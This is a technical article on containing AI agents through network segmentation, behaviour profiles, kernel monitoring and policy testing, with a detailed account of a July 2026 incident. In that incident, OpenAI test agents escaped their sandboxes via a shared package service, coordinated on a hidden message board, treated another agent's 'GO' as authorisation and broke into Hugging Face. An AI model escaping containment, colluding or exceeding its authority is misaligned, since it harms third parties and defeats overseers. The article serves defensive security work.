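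According to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*, NemoClaw leaves all application-layer security to OpenClaw, including the detection of injected prompts, which OpenClaw does partly by matching known phrases. NemoClaw covers the network, process and kernel layers well, but an operator needs another component to decide which ticket S may read.

According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the company's design logs every model call, tool call and result, so an investigator can reconstruct a whole run. The separation also cut the median wait for the first word of output by roughly 60%. This gain came from not starting a container until the agent needs one, so an operator who adds a gateway to an existing agent will not see it. VentureBeat therefore goes too far in concluding that the result disposes of the objection that security slows systems down.

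The choice also depends on whom the operator trusts. Anthropic runs the vault and the proxy as part of a hosted service, whereas NemoClaw stores the model key in a file on the operator's own machine (NVIDIA, 2026).

### From observing to refusing

Turning on default deny for an agent already at work will probably break something. NVIDIA notes that OpenShell has an audit mode as well as an enforcing mode. An audit mode typically allows requests that break a rule but records them. The operator can review those records, add the rules that legitimate work needs, and then switch to enforcing mode.

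The observation period has to include rare work, such as the coding agent's releases. Turning every observed connection into a rule is unsafe, because if an attacker has already compromised an agent, its traffic includes the attacker's connections. Somebody who knows the agent's job should justify each rule.

For a new agent, NVIDIA suggests the opposite order, starting with a minimal policy and widening it based on the log of refused connections. OpenShell allows network rules to be changed without a restart, but NVIDIA points out that file and process rules lock when the sandbox starts, so fixing a mistake in them means building a new sandbox.

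A person has to decide on unforeseen requests. NVIDIA prefers approving them one at a time to permanently widening the policy. VentureBeat warns that the operator's workload then grows with the agent's activity, and people who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic had better results from letting Claude Code act without asking inside a clear boundary. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that allows writing in the workspace and blocks the network by default.

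Refusing an agent's requests can also change how it behaves. Anthropic observes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody wrote down. A clear error message gives an honest agent a reason to stop and report the problem. A burst of refused requests from one agent deserves attention, whether the cause is an attack or an overly strict rule.

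### Anthropic's guide and its critics

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces the guide it published in May 2026 for organisations that deploy agents. The guide contains a three-tier framework and an eight-phase plan that covers identity, access, sandboxing, inputs and outputs, and memory. According to a reader's notes, jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, the free file contains eight of the guide's 34 pages and stops before the tiers. The fullest public account of the tiers is *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) by Pomerium, which sells access proxies.

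Pomerium gives these requirements for the controls that matter most to segmentation:

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens | Certificates, mutual authentication | Identity held in security hardware, attestation |
| Access | Permissions by role, default deny | Permissions that depend on context, temporary increases | A new decision for every action |
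| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that shields a program from its host |

Anthropic's announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium and Resilient Cyber use the names in the table. A supplier who claims the "Advanced" tier could therefore mean the middle or top tier, so a buyer should ask for the list of controls.

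Pomerium reports that the guide treats identity as the main control for isolation and network segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker who reaches a network boundary can pass through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Each service should therefore accept only the callers listed in its policy, as T does in the shop.

Anthropic's best-known advice is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Extra network hops, unusual port numbers, rate limits and codes sent by text message only slow an attacker down, which doesn't stop software that can keep retrying. According to jc-aiwiki, the controls that pass this test include credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire, and the absence of a network path.

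*Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* applies the question to the guide's own baseline. Short-lived tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A thief who copies one can use it until it expires, so expiry shortens the attack but doesn't prevent it. The objection is sound, and is a reason to prefer the certificate in the shop's example, which is useless without its private key. If the key is in S's memory, an attacker who controls the machine may be able to copy it too. Only keeping the key in security hardware prevents this.

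The critic in Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* doubts that retries are nearly free, since model use costs money. That is true for attackers who run their own models, but when an attacker hijacks S, the shop pays for the model calls.

The test needs care with rate limits. Resilient Cyber counts them among hard boundaries, which an agent cannot override, whereas the guide counts them as friction. Both can be right, depending on how the limit is set. A limit of ten rows a minute slows the theft of 10,000 tickets, which would take about 17 hours, but doesn't stop it. A limit of 50 rows per task, after which the gateway refuses further requests, prevents the theft within that task.

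Agentic Mesh accepts the guide's controls on identity, tools and sandboxes as a baseline, but makes the more basic criticism that nothing in the guide checks whether a particular action belongs to the current task. An agent could pass every check and still approve the wrong invoice. The guide's top tier does authorise each action afresh, so the gap may be smaller than Agentic Mesh suggests, but rechecking the same broad permission would not close it. Closing it requires a rule like the shop's, which compares the customer in the request with the customer in the queue.

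Resilient Cyber argues that sandboxes for each agent will be hard to build in most organisations, because they still have flat networks and old systems that cannot use modern identities. Its author, who worked on zero trust for US agencies, puts most organisations near the bottom of the maturity scale of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyber-defence agency. The hosts of the podcast Practical AI (2026) add that Anthropic has a commercial interest, because it sells the agents that the guide would help companies deploy.

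### How much microsegmentation helps

Few studies have measured the effects of microsegmentation, and the main ones concern conventional networks. In *Towards a zero trust micro segmentation network security strategy* (2021), Basta and colleagues proposed an evaluation method, noting that the literature contained almost no assessments of microsegmentation's impact. They used two types of graph to compare a network before and after segmentation. The first measured exposure, including how many machines each machine could reach and how central each one was. The second, an attack graph, measured how well the network could resist an attacker with a particular goal. Exposure fell and robustness improved by 60% to 90%.

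These are properties of a graph, and removing connections is bound to improve most of them. In the shop, new rules and separate memories cut the share of components within S's reach from 100% to 33%. That is within the range Basta and colleagues found, yet S could still mail out 10,000 tickets. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) identifies a related problem. Studies like that of Basta and colleagues judge segmentation by its effect on security and do not directly measure how segmented a network is, so it is hard to tell how much protection a given amount of segmentation provides.

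The only figures here for an attacker's effort come from a test that Illumio, which sells the segmentation product, released with the security firm Bishop Fox. Security Boulevard's *Illumio and Bishop Fox Release First-of-its-kind Test Report* (2020) says that with rules around each application, finding and reaching a target was 4.5 times as difficult on a network of 100 workloads and 22 times as difficult on one of 1,000. These results predate today's agents, and Anthropic's test discounts this kind of increase in difficulty. If software can make 22 times as many attempts with little effort, the advantage may largely disappear.

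None of these evaluations measured how much segmentation reduced the damage from a hijacked AI agent. The case for segmenting agents rests on the reach calculation and on incidents in which data leaked because a boundary was missing. This evidence supports removing particular paths, but not a claim that microsegmentation cuts losses by any given percentage.

### Testing that refused connections are refused

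A policy file records what the operator meant to block, but only a test shows whether the block works. For example, NVIDIA (2026) claims that agent code can't reach the network except through OpenShell's proxy, and an operator can test this with a short script that attempts the forbidden actions. The script should run inside S's environment, under S's real identity. The test needn't involve the model, which might not attempt those actions and so make a broken boundary appear to work.

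| Attempt from inside S's environment | What should refuse it | A fault that would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to an outside server by name, by numeric address and over IPv6 | Network rule | The rule covers only one form of address |
| Connect to the tool gateway from a newly written script | Process rule | The rule names the machine but not the program |
| Open a password file through a link in the work folder | Kernel | The check looks at the link and not at the file behind it |
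| Reply to an address other than the author's | Tool gateway | The gateway checks the function but not the argument |
| Read the tickets of customer 89 during customer 88's case | Data rule | The customer number comes from S |
| Query T without going through the gateway | T's list of callers | T accepts anyone on the network |

The operator should then copy S's credential to another machine and try it there. If the gateway accepts it, anyone who steals the credential can use it.

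A forbidden connection may fail only because the server is down, so each forbidden attempt needs to be paired with a similar permitted request that succeeds at the same moment, such as reading customer 88's tickets during customer 88's case. The log should show the refusal and the rule that caused it. The operator should also stop the policy engine for a minute and confirm that the gateway then refuses everything, since some gateways let requests through when the policy engine doesn't respond.

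Custom components deserve the most testing, because Anthropic found that the standard virtual machines and kernel filters held up while its own proxy failed. Start-up should be tested too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. NemoClaw's *Network policies* describes the Landlock file protection as "best-effort", which usually means that an older kernel applies only the parts it supports. File rules may therefore differ between machines, so the tests should run on every type of machine in use.

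Rules that worked at launch can stop working as applications and machines change. Akamai's *Transform zero trust segmentation with continuous attack-based validation* recommends emulating attacks continuously. Akamai sells a product for this with the testing firm SafeBreach, but a scheduled script can do much of the same testing for a system as small as the shop's. The operator should also run the script after every change to the policy, the tools or the model. NVIDIA also requires tests whenever a new agent is added, to prove that the agent does not look for credentials in places its operator has switched off.

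## How damage crosses segment boundaries

Even if a test script confirms that the enforcement points block every forbidden connection, an attacker who has hijacked an agent can still use the permitted ones, some of which lead into other segments. Damage can spread through a service that every segment calls, storage that several agents can write to, a channel that carries more than its rule was meant to allow, or a request to an agent with broader permissions.

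### Services that every segment calls

Most programs depend on shared services, such as a log collector or a package mirror, which supplies copies of the software that programs install. The shop's policy adds a tool gateway and a model gateway, which carry all of the support agent S's traffic. The reporting agent R and the coding agent C would normally use them too. No rule allows S to connect to R, but an attacker who used S to take over the tool gateway could reach everything behind it. The operator can allow for this by calculating each agent's reach twice, once assuming the shared services are sound and once assuming an attacker controls them.

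A shared service often has more network access than the programs that call it. A package mirror usually needs the internet to download new packages, so it can connect segments that have no internet access to the internet. The security vendor Rapid7 therefore counts package mirrors and similar services as part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet.

The firewall's log doesn't reveal misuse of such a service, because a rule permits every connection involved. The service's own log may show requests for things other than packages, or outgoing connections to addresses that don't host packages. The operator can trace these to a particular agent only if each agent has its own login.

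Giving each segment its own package mirror limits what an attacker gains by taking one over. If twelve agents share a mirror, a compromised agent that takes it over exposes the other eleven, compared with only two if each group of three has its own. Separate mirrors are no harder to take over, since they all run the same software with the same flaws, and any mirror with internet access still gives the attacker a route to the internet. It is safer to give the mirrors no internet access and have another program, which no agent can call, download approved packages and copy them in.

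### Storage that several agents can change

Giving S and R separate memories closed the route through the shop's notes, but other services also store data as a side effect. A package mirror that downloads on demand keeps a copy of whatever it fetches. If it shows those copies to all its users, one agent's request changes what the others see, even if none of them has permission to write. A mirror safely separates agents only if no agent's request can change what another agent sees. A mirror that the operator fills in advance can meet this condition.

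The sign to look for in the logs is one agent reading data that another agent created for an unrelated task. Reviewers who check one agent at a time would miss this, because each write and each read can look harmless on its own.

Some agents need to exchange data. If S needs sales figures from R, R can write them to a table that S cannot change and that accepts only dates and numbers. A hijacked R could still enter false figures, but it could not use the table to send S written instructions.

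### The encrypted connection to the model provider

As Li and colleagues pointed out for supercomputing centres, a hijacked agent can put stolen data into the text it sends to its model's provider, where encryption hides it from scanners. The attacker still has to collect the data, for example by having the agent use the attacker's own account with that provider. Some providers also run tools such as web search on their own computers, so a request over the permitted connection can cause the provider to contact an outside address without that traffic passing through the operator's firewall.

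A gateway that adds the operator's key to each request, as in NVIDIA's design, can keep the agent from using another account. The gateway should also refuse requests that switch on provider tools the agent doesn't need. If the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway and the gateway opens a second one to the provider, the operator can inspect and log the text as it passes through. Inspection may still miss data the agent encoded, and the gateway becomes another shared service that handles every agent's text.

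Counting the volume of text is cruder, but it also covers encoded data. The count needs care because agents usually resend the whole conversation each time they call the model. If each step adds *a* kilobytes and a task takes *n* steps, the agent sends

a + 2a + … + na = a · n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 5 kilobytes of text and resends all the earlier text, a 6-step task sends 105 kilobytes and a 12-step task sends 390. A long but legitimate task can therefore look like a data leak in the logs. A gateway that counts only new text would record 30 and 60 kilobytes.

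Suppose R normally adds 100 kilobytes of new text a week, and the gateway refuses anything beyond 200 kilobytes. If a customer record takes up 200 bytes, a hijacked R can send at most 1,000 records a week and needs 200 weeks to send all 200,000, or fewer if it compresses them. A volume budget limits a leak without preventing it, and it works only where normal traffic is small compared with the data at risk. If a coding agent routinely sends most of a repository to its model, a budget large enough to allow that work would be too large to protect the code.

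### Delegation to an agent with wider rights

A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its own rights on someone else's behalf. S would turn C into one by persuading it to make a harmful change to the shop's website. The code repository's log would record the change under C, which has permission to write there, and would contain no record of S or the ticket that started the chain. To make the chain visible, each request has to carry the identity of the agent and task it came from, and every service has to log both.

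Muruaga's rule for delegation would limit C to what both agents are allowed to do, which would stop S from borrowing C's rights. S and C have no tools or data stores in common, so the rule would block the request completely. It would also block useful delegation, since an agent usually asks another to do something it can't do itself. The operator could instead let S file a bug report with fixed fields and have a developer decide whether C should work on it. C would then act on the developer's authority, but it should still treat the report's text as untrusted.

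### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Shared services, shared storage and a form of delegation all played a part. OpenAI's technical report describes the systems involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses what the agents did, using messages and transcripts from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI-safety group Redwood Research.

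The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software. Each worked in its own sandbox, and separate network controls blocked direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most tests. The agents installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network.

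Artifactory provided a path across the other boundaries. It had internet access to download packages and did not isolate its users' activity, and until early July many workloads shared a login for it. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, even though the agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which had previously unknown flaws.

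According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board inside Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

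Each of these figures comes from a single investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that those agents made mistakes. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

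The agents also assigned each other work. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. The other agent had no authority to approve this, and no system checked whether it did.

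Wijk and colleagues inspected the Artifactory storage area that contained the main message board. Excluding the messages, they judged that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use of a package service. A check for requests unrelated to packages would have found many.

### How long detection took

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
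| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports that something is scanning the research network. |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity brings Artifactory down. Responders find that someone has taken it over, and they rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
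| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents run code on a Hugging Face worker. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion. |

The alert of 27 June concerned an earlier ExploitGym run. Responders found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a path through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the Artifactory failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Their repairs removed the shared login and blocked the functions that agents had exploited, and the rebuild erased the messages. Agents in the new runs still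 shared one Artifactory instance with internet access, and they found new ways to misuse it within about a day of the restart.

From then, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the activity. The alert of 19 July came almost eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. It was triggered by unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and investigators only connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected the intrusion itself. More sensitive alarms alone would not have eliminated the delay, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the message board twice without permanently stopping the tests.

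### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from the test environment and removed Artifactory from it. Its longer-term design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service that certain tasks need. OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent workloads from changing their own network limits, and checks that look for unusual volumes and data leaving the network over approved connections.

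High-risk code now has to run inside a virtual machine, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still call. It doesn't specify whether each workload will get its own package service, which would most directly separate the agents from one another.

OpenAI is adding monitoring tripwires, sensors on the host machines, and tools to halt a whole class of tests quickly. It also requires automated review of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. No such review ran on the July tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This test favours the system, because OpenAI has been improving it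 with knowledge of what the agents did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said in November that its monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools.

### An ordinary failure or a new kind of attacker

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the incident as a case for familiar remedies, such as isolating whatever runs code, least privilege and short-lived credentials. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not the steps of the attack. The facts about Artifactory support this view. Without knowing how capable the agents were, an engineer could have drawn a map of the kind described earlier, with arrows from every agent to a common service and from that service to the internet.

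Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". On this reading, ordinary safety margins are too small for capable agents. The evidence is that the agents in this incident found several previously unknown flaws and were back on the internet about two days after OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew of.

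The number of agents matters as well. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, each with an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

A barrier that almost always stops one agent would then probably fail against the whole group, with about two agents escaping on average. If those agents can post their method on a message board, all the others can use it too. Separating the agents would prevent one agent's discovery from spreading, though it would not make the first escape less likely. A larger number of capable agents therefore strengthens the usual argument for segmentation, but also makes it unwise to rely on any single boundary.

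The case more strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that repairing known flaws in a shared service is a poor substitute for removing the sharing. OpenAI tried such repairs in early July, and the message board came back. The case can't show that separate instances would have prevented the attack, because some agents gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes and might have found another way out.

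The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and the model behind most of the activity was a research model trained for persistence. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that answers support tickets has less reason to search for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, so the intrusion is a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

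A controlled comparison would give stronger evidence about segmentation, but nobody has published one that keeps the agents and tasks the same while giving each agent its own package service. OpenAI has since made a comparison of this kind for other safeguards. It measured how often agents taking ExploitGym try to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software used for ChatGPT.

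## Checking an agent against declared limits

A hijacked agent can do damage through connections its job requires, and rules about connections won't reveal that damage. The operator also has to record what the agent does and compare the record with the limits in the agent's behaviour profile.

### Writing a behaviour profile

Li and colleagues group the limits in AEGIS, their system for supercomputing clusters, into five kinds: data access, network, tools, execution, and data flow between projects or agents. Someone who knows the shop could write a profile for the support agent S by hand in the same five parts:

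```
profile:    support-ticket
applies to: shop/agents/support, one ticket from the queue
expires:    when the ticket closes, or after 20 minutes

data access
  tickets of task.customer only, max 50 rows per task     refuse
  all tasks together: max 400 ticket rows per hour        report
  files: read /opt/support; read, write /work/{task.id}   refuse
network
  tool gateway and model gateway only                     refuse
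  new text sent to the model: max 60 KB per task          refuse
tools
  tickets.read, mail.reply, memory.read, memory.write     refuse
  mail.reply only after tickets.read                      refuse
execution
  no program except /opt/support/agent                    refuse
data flow
  R and C read nothing that S wrote in the last 8 days    report
```

The right-hand column gives the response when S exceeds a limit. Most lines repeat or tighten the shop's default-deny policy, but the hourly total and the data-flow rule cover more than one task or agent. If S handles 40 tickets an hour and usually needs five rows for each, it reads about 200 rows an hour, but the limit of 50 rows per task alone would let it read 2,000 in the same hour.

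An operator with many similar agents can start from a template. AEGIS has templates for data analysis, simulation steering and model training. A template can supply the general shape of the file and network rules, but somebody still has to fill in the details. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied how much detail ordinary rules leave out. They examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and found 1,361 rules:

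| What a checker would need | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One system event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| The history of several events | 16% | Run the tests before committing a change |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

Of the rules that software could check, 74% depended on the project or the current task. For example, a checker can't apply "Run the full test suite" until someone has looked up which command runs the tests.

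A language model can look up such details, and AEGIS can use one to infer a whole profile from a task description, but the results need review. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 access rules from English into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations were correct. When software split each rule into parts, restricted the model to approved field names and tested the output, the share rose to 50.3%. A translation counted as correct only if it also passed a coding style check, so some of the failures may have been harmless. But passing the tests does not prove that a translation matches the intended rule.

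They describe four errors that a compiler does not catch. In S's profile, these could take the following forms:

| Error | What the operator meant | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refusal | S must never mail anyone but the ticket's author | "Not allowed" as a default, with no rule that actively refuses |
| Dropped condition | S may read the tickets of the customer whose case is open | S may read tickets |
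| Role instead of individual | The agent assigned to this ticket may reply | Any support agent may reply |
| Missing default | Refuse whatever no rule allows | Rules that allow some requests and give no answer for others |

Dropped conditions are the greatest danger for the shop, since only a condition protects other customers' tickets. The single prompt left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that had one. The shop's test script would reveal this error because it already requests customer 89's tickets during customer 88's case.

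Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried inferring the permissions a task needs from its text. On 100 test tasks from an invented company, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system was fit to refuse requests only if it withheld necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reached a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

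*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy-writing model only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so that text the agent reads later cannot loosen the initial policy. That works if the operator can trust the user. But S's tasks arrive as tickets from strangers, and if the model inferred S's limits from a ticket, an attacker who wrote the ticket could influence them. For S, the model should work from the operator's description of the job.

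### How AEGIS checks a running agent

AEGIS works on clusters where a scheduler called Slurm starts each job. It checks an agent in five steps:

1. Binding: A constraint manager compiles the profile, signs it and ties it to the agent's job number. An attacker therefore cannot substitute a looser profile.
2. Recording: A collector on each machine records six system calls, which open a file, read, write, connect to an address, send data and start a program.
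3. Signing: Every second, by default, the collector signs a bundle of evidence. The bundle contains the log of accesses, running totals of data, and a hash of the agent's process state.
4. Verification: A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and issues one of five verdicts, from "compliant" to "critical violation". It also sends the collectors random challenges to prevent them from delaying reports.
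5. Correlation: The verifier combines the records of all agents on the cluster. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time, it raises an alert.

Another component then responds in proportion to the verdict. Each entry in the verifier's decision log depends on a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the chain.

The collector uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that before running a program, the kernel verifies that it will finish and stay within its own memory, which makes eBPF safe enough for production machines. An agent cannot avoid the recording by having a script do the work, because the script also has to go through the kernel.

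Kernel records contain little about the meaning of an action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, points out that these records contain calls such as "connect" and "write" but not "send email" or "query database". It therefore treats kernel monitoring as useful for enforcing outright prohibitions but poor for judging actions whose acceptability depends on context. S does nearly all its work over encrypted connections to two gateways, so reading customer 88's tickets would look the same in the kernel's records as reading customer 89's. To apply AEGIS's method to S, the operator would have to add the tool gateway's log to the evidence.

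The running totals can also be too low, because a program can map a file into memory and use its contents without making a read call, and Linux has more ways of sending data than the calls on AEGIS's list. The collector would still record that the program opened the file and made the connection, but a volume limit is easier to enforce at a gateway that handles the data itself.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows who produced a statement, not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. AEGIS works only if the kernel and the collector are sound, which Li and colleagues state as an assumption. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. They would also have controlled any collector running inside those machines, so it is safer to run the collector on the host.

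The period over which the verifier matches writes with reads has to suit the agents' work. The shop's reporting agent R runs once a week. If the verifier kept records for only an hour, S could leave a file on a shared server on Tuesday and R could read it on Friday without an alert. The profile therefore sets this period to eight days. A longer period also flags more legitimate sharing, so the operator has to list the exchanges that the agents' jobs require.

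### Testing AEGIS

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core machine with four kinds of attack, each repeated three times. AEGIS detected all twelve attacks in the first bundle of evidence after each attack began.

| Attack | Rules that the agent broke | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a shared data file | Forbidden path, unapproved address | 68 bytes |
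| Hidden instructions that a neighbouring job left in a temporary folder | Network rules | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | Sensitive file, limits on outgoing data | 519 bytes |
| Two agents passing data between them | Forbidden path, write-then-read rule | 503 bytes |

The median time to detection was about 500 milliseconds for every attack. This figure mainly reflects the reporting schedule, because the experimenters began each attack halfway through a one-second interval. When they changed the interval to ten seconds, detection took five seconds. An attack that began just after a bundle went out would go undetected for almost the full interval.

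Likewise, the test attacks sent few bytes before detection because they had little to send. If the shop's 10,000 tickets take up a kilobyte each, a thief could copy them all in half a second over a 20-megabyte-per-second connection, and the alert would arrive as the theft finished.

A second set of tests replayed the same kinds of attack in a controlled program rather than on the live system. AEGIS again detected all four. A scanner for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two, and software that analysed one agent at a time caught none. Switching off any one of four specialised checks (volume limits, sensitive files, write-then-read patterns and known injection phrases) reduced detection to 75%. Using only rules about file paths reduced it to zero.

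This last test paired each specialised check with one attack, so the loss of exactly a quarter of the detections followed from the test's design. The result shows that each check works on the attack meant for it, but not that four checks are enough. The file audit caught two attacks in the comparison, so the zero does not show that path rules are useless.

The fourth check looks for known injection phrases in tool outputs and in messages between agents. It is off by default in AEGIS, so a default installation would have missed the compromised tool in the controlled test. An attacker can also evade the check by rewording the instruction, a weakness that Li and colleagues criticise in older defences. On the live system, the compromised tool broke ordinary rules about files and outgoing data, so the check matters only for versions of the attack that avoid those rules.

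#### What the numbers can support

Detecting 12 attacks out of 12 does not establish a detection rate of 100%. If the trials were independent, the lowest rate p compatible with the result at 95% confidence would satisfy

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

However, the trials were repeats, and fixed rules applied to the same attack will normally give the same answer all three times. Counting only the four different attacks gives 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. Even that figure is valid only if the four are a random sample of possible attacks, but the researchers who built the system also chose the attacks. Fixing the profile first and having another team attack it would be a harder test.

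AEGIS raised no alerts in six benign workflows with 42 actions, some of which came close to the limits. By the same method, the false alarm rate could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9% per action

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could then produce about 69 false alarms a day. Actions in one workflow share a profile and tend to succeed or fail together, so it may be fairer to count workflows, up to 39% of which could raise a false alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out false alarms. To show that fewer than one action in 1,000 causes a false alarm, an operator would need about 3,000 independent actions without an alert, which a busy agent can produce within days.

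Zheng and colleagues found many more errors in a broader test. Their ActPlane system applies rules in the kernel, and they had a model translate 38 rules from 15 real projects into ActPlane's language. They tested it on 190 recorded stretches of work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant cases, almost always because the model had written too broad a rule. After the model revised its rules using the cases it had got wrong, detection rose to 95% on the same cases, though it would probably be lower on new ones. Both tests suggest that mistakes in the profile matter more than mistakes in applying it.

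In a controlled scaling test, AEGIS's checks slowed mixed workloads only slightly, by about 1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500. In stress tests that only opened and read files, those operations took about a quarter longer.

### Refusing an action or reporting it

If an operator can write down in advance that an agent may not open a file, the system could refuse the request. AEGIS reports a violation only after the agent has acted. On the live system, each of the four attacks broke at least one rule that a firewall or the kernel's file rules could have enforced at the time. AEGIS attaches its collector to tracepoints, which can record a system call but cannot refuse it. ActPlane uses another type of kernel hook that can refuse a call before it takes effect, and running all of ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by only 1.9%.

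The objection is right about single actions with a clear limit, which is why most lines in S's profile end in "refuse". Li and colleagues themselves suggest stronger enforcement on selected resources when a request is made. The harder cases involve running totals, sequences of actions, and patterns across several agents.

In Sapien, from Google, a model writes a policy for each task as a pattern of permitted tool calls, and later calls can depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the agent has to read the list of invoices first. It can then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on the list. Sapien's engine tracks every position in the pattern that the agent could have reached and refuses any call that fits none of them.

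To test this, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether any permitted series of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93–95% of attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools blocked 83–87%. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer, the attackers' goals required tools that the agent also needed for its tasks. Sapien blocked 65% of the 212 attacks, and the list blocked 32%. More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien on either set depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent wrote, such as a false statement in a permitted file.

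A gateway that records earlier calls can refuse some sequences of calls, so reporting isn't always necessary when history matters. Reporting is useful when the gateway lacks part of the history, or when a wrong refusal would do too much harm.

#### Volume limits

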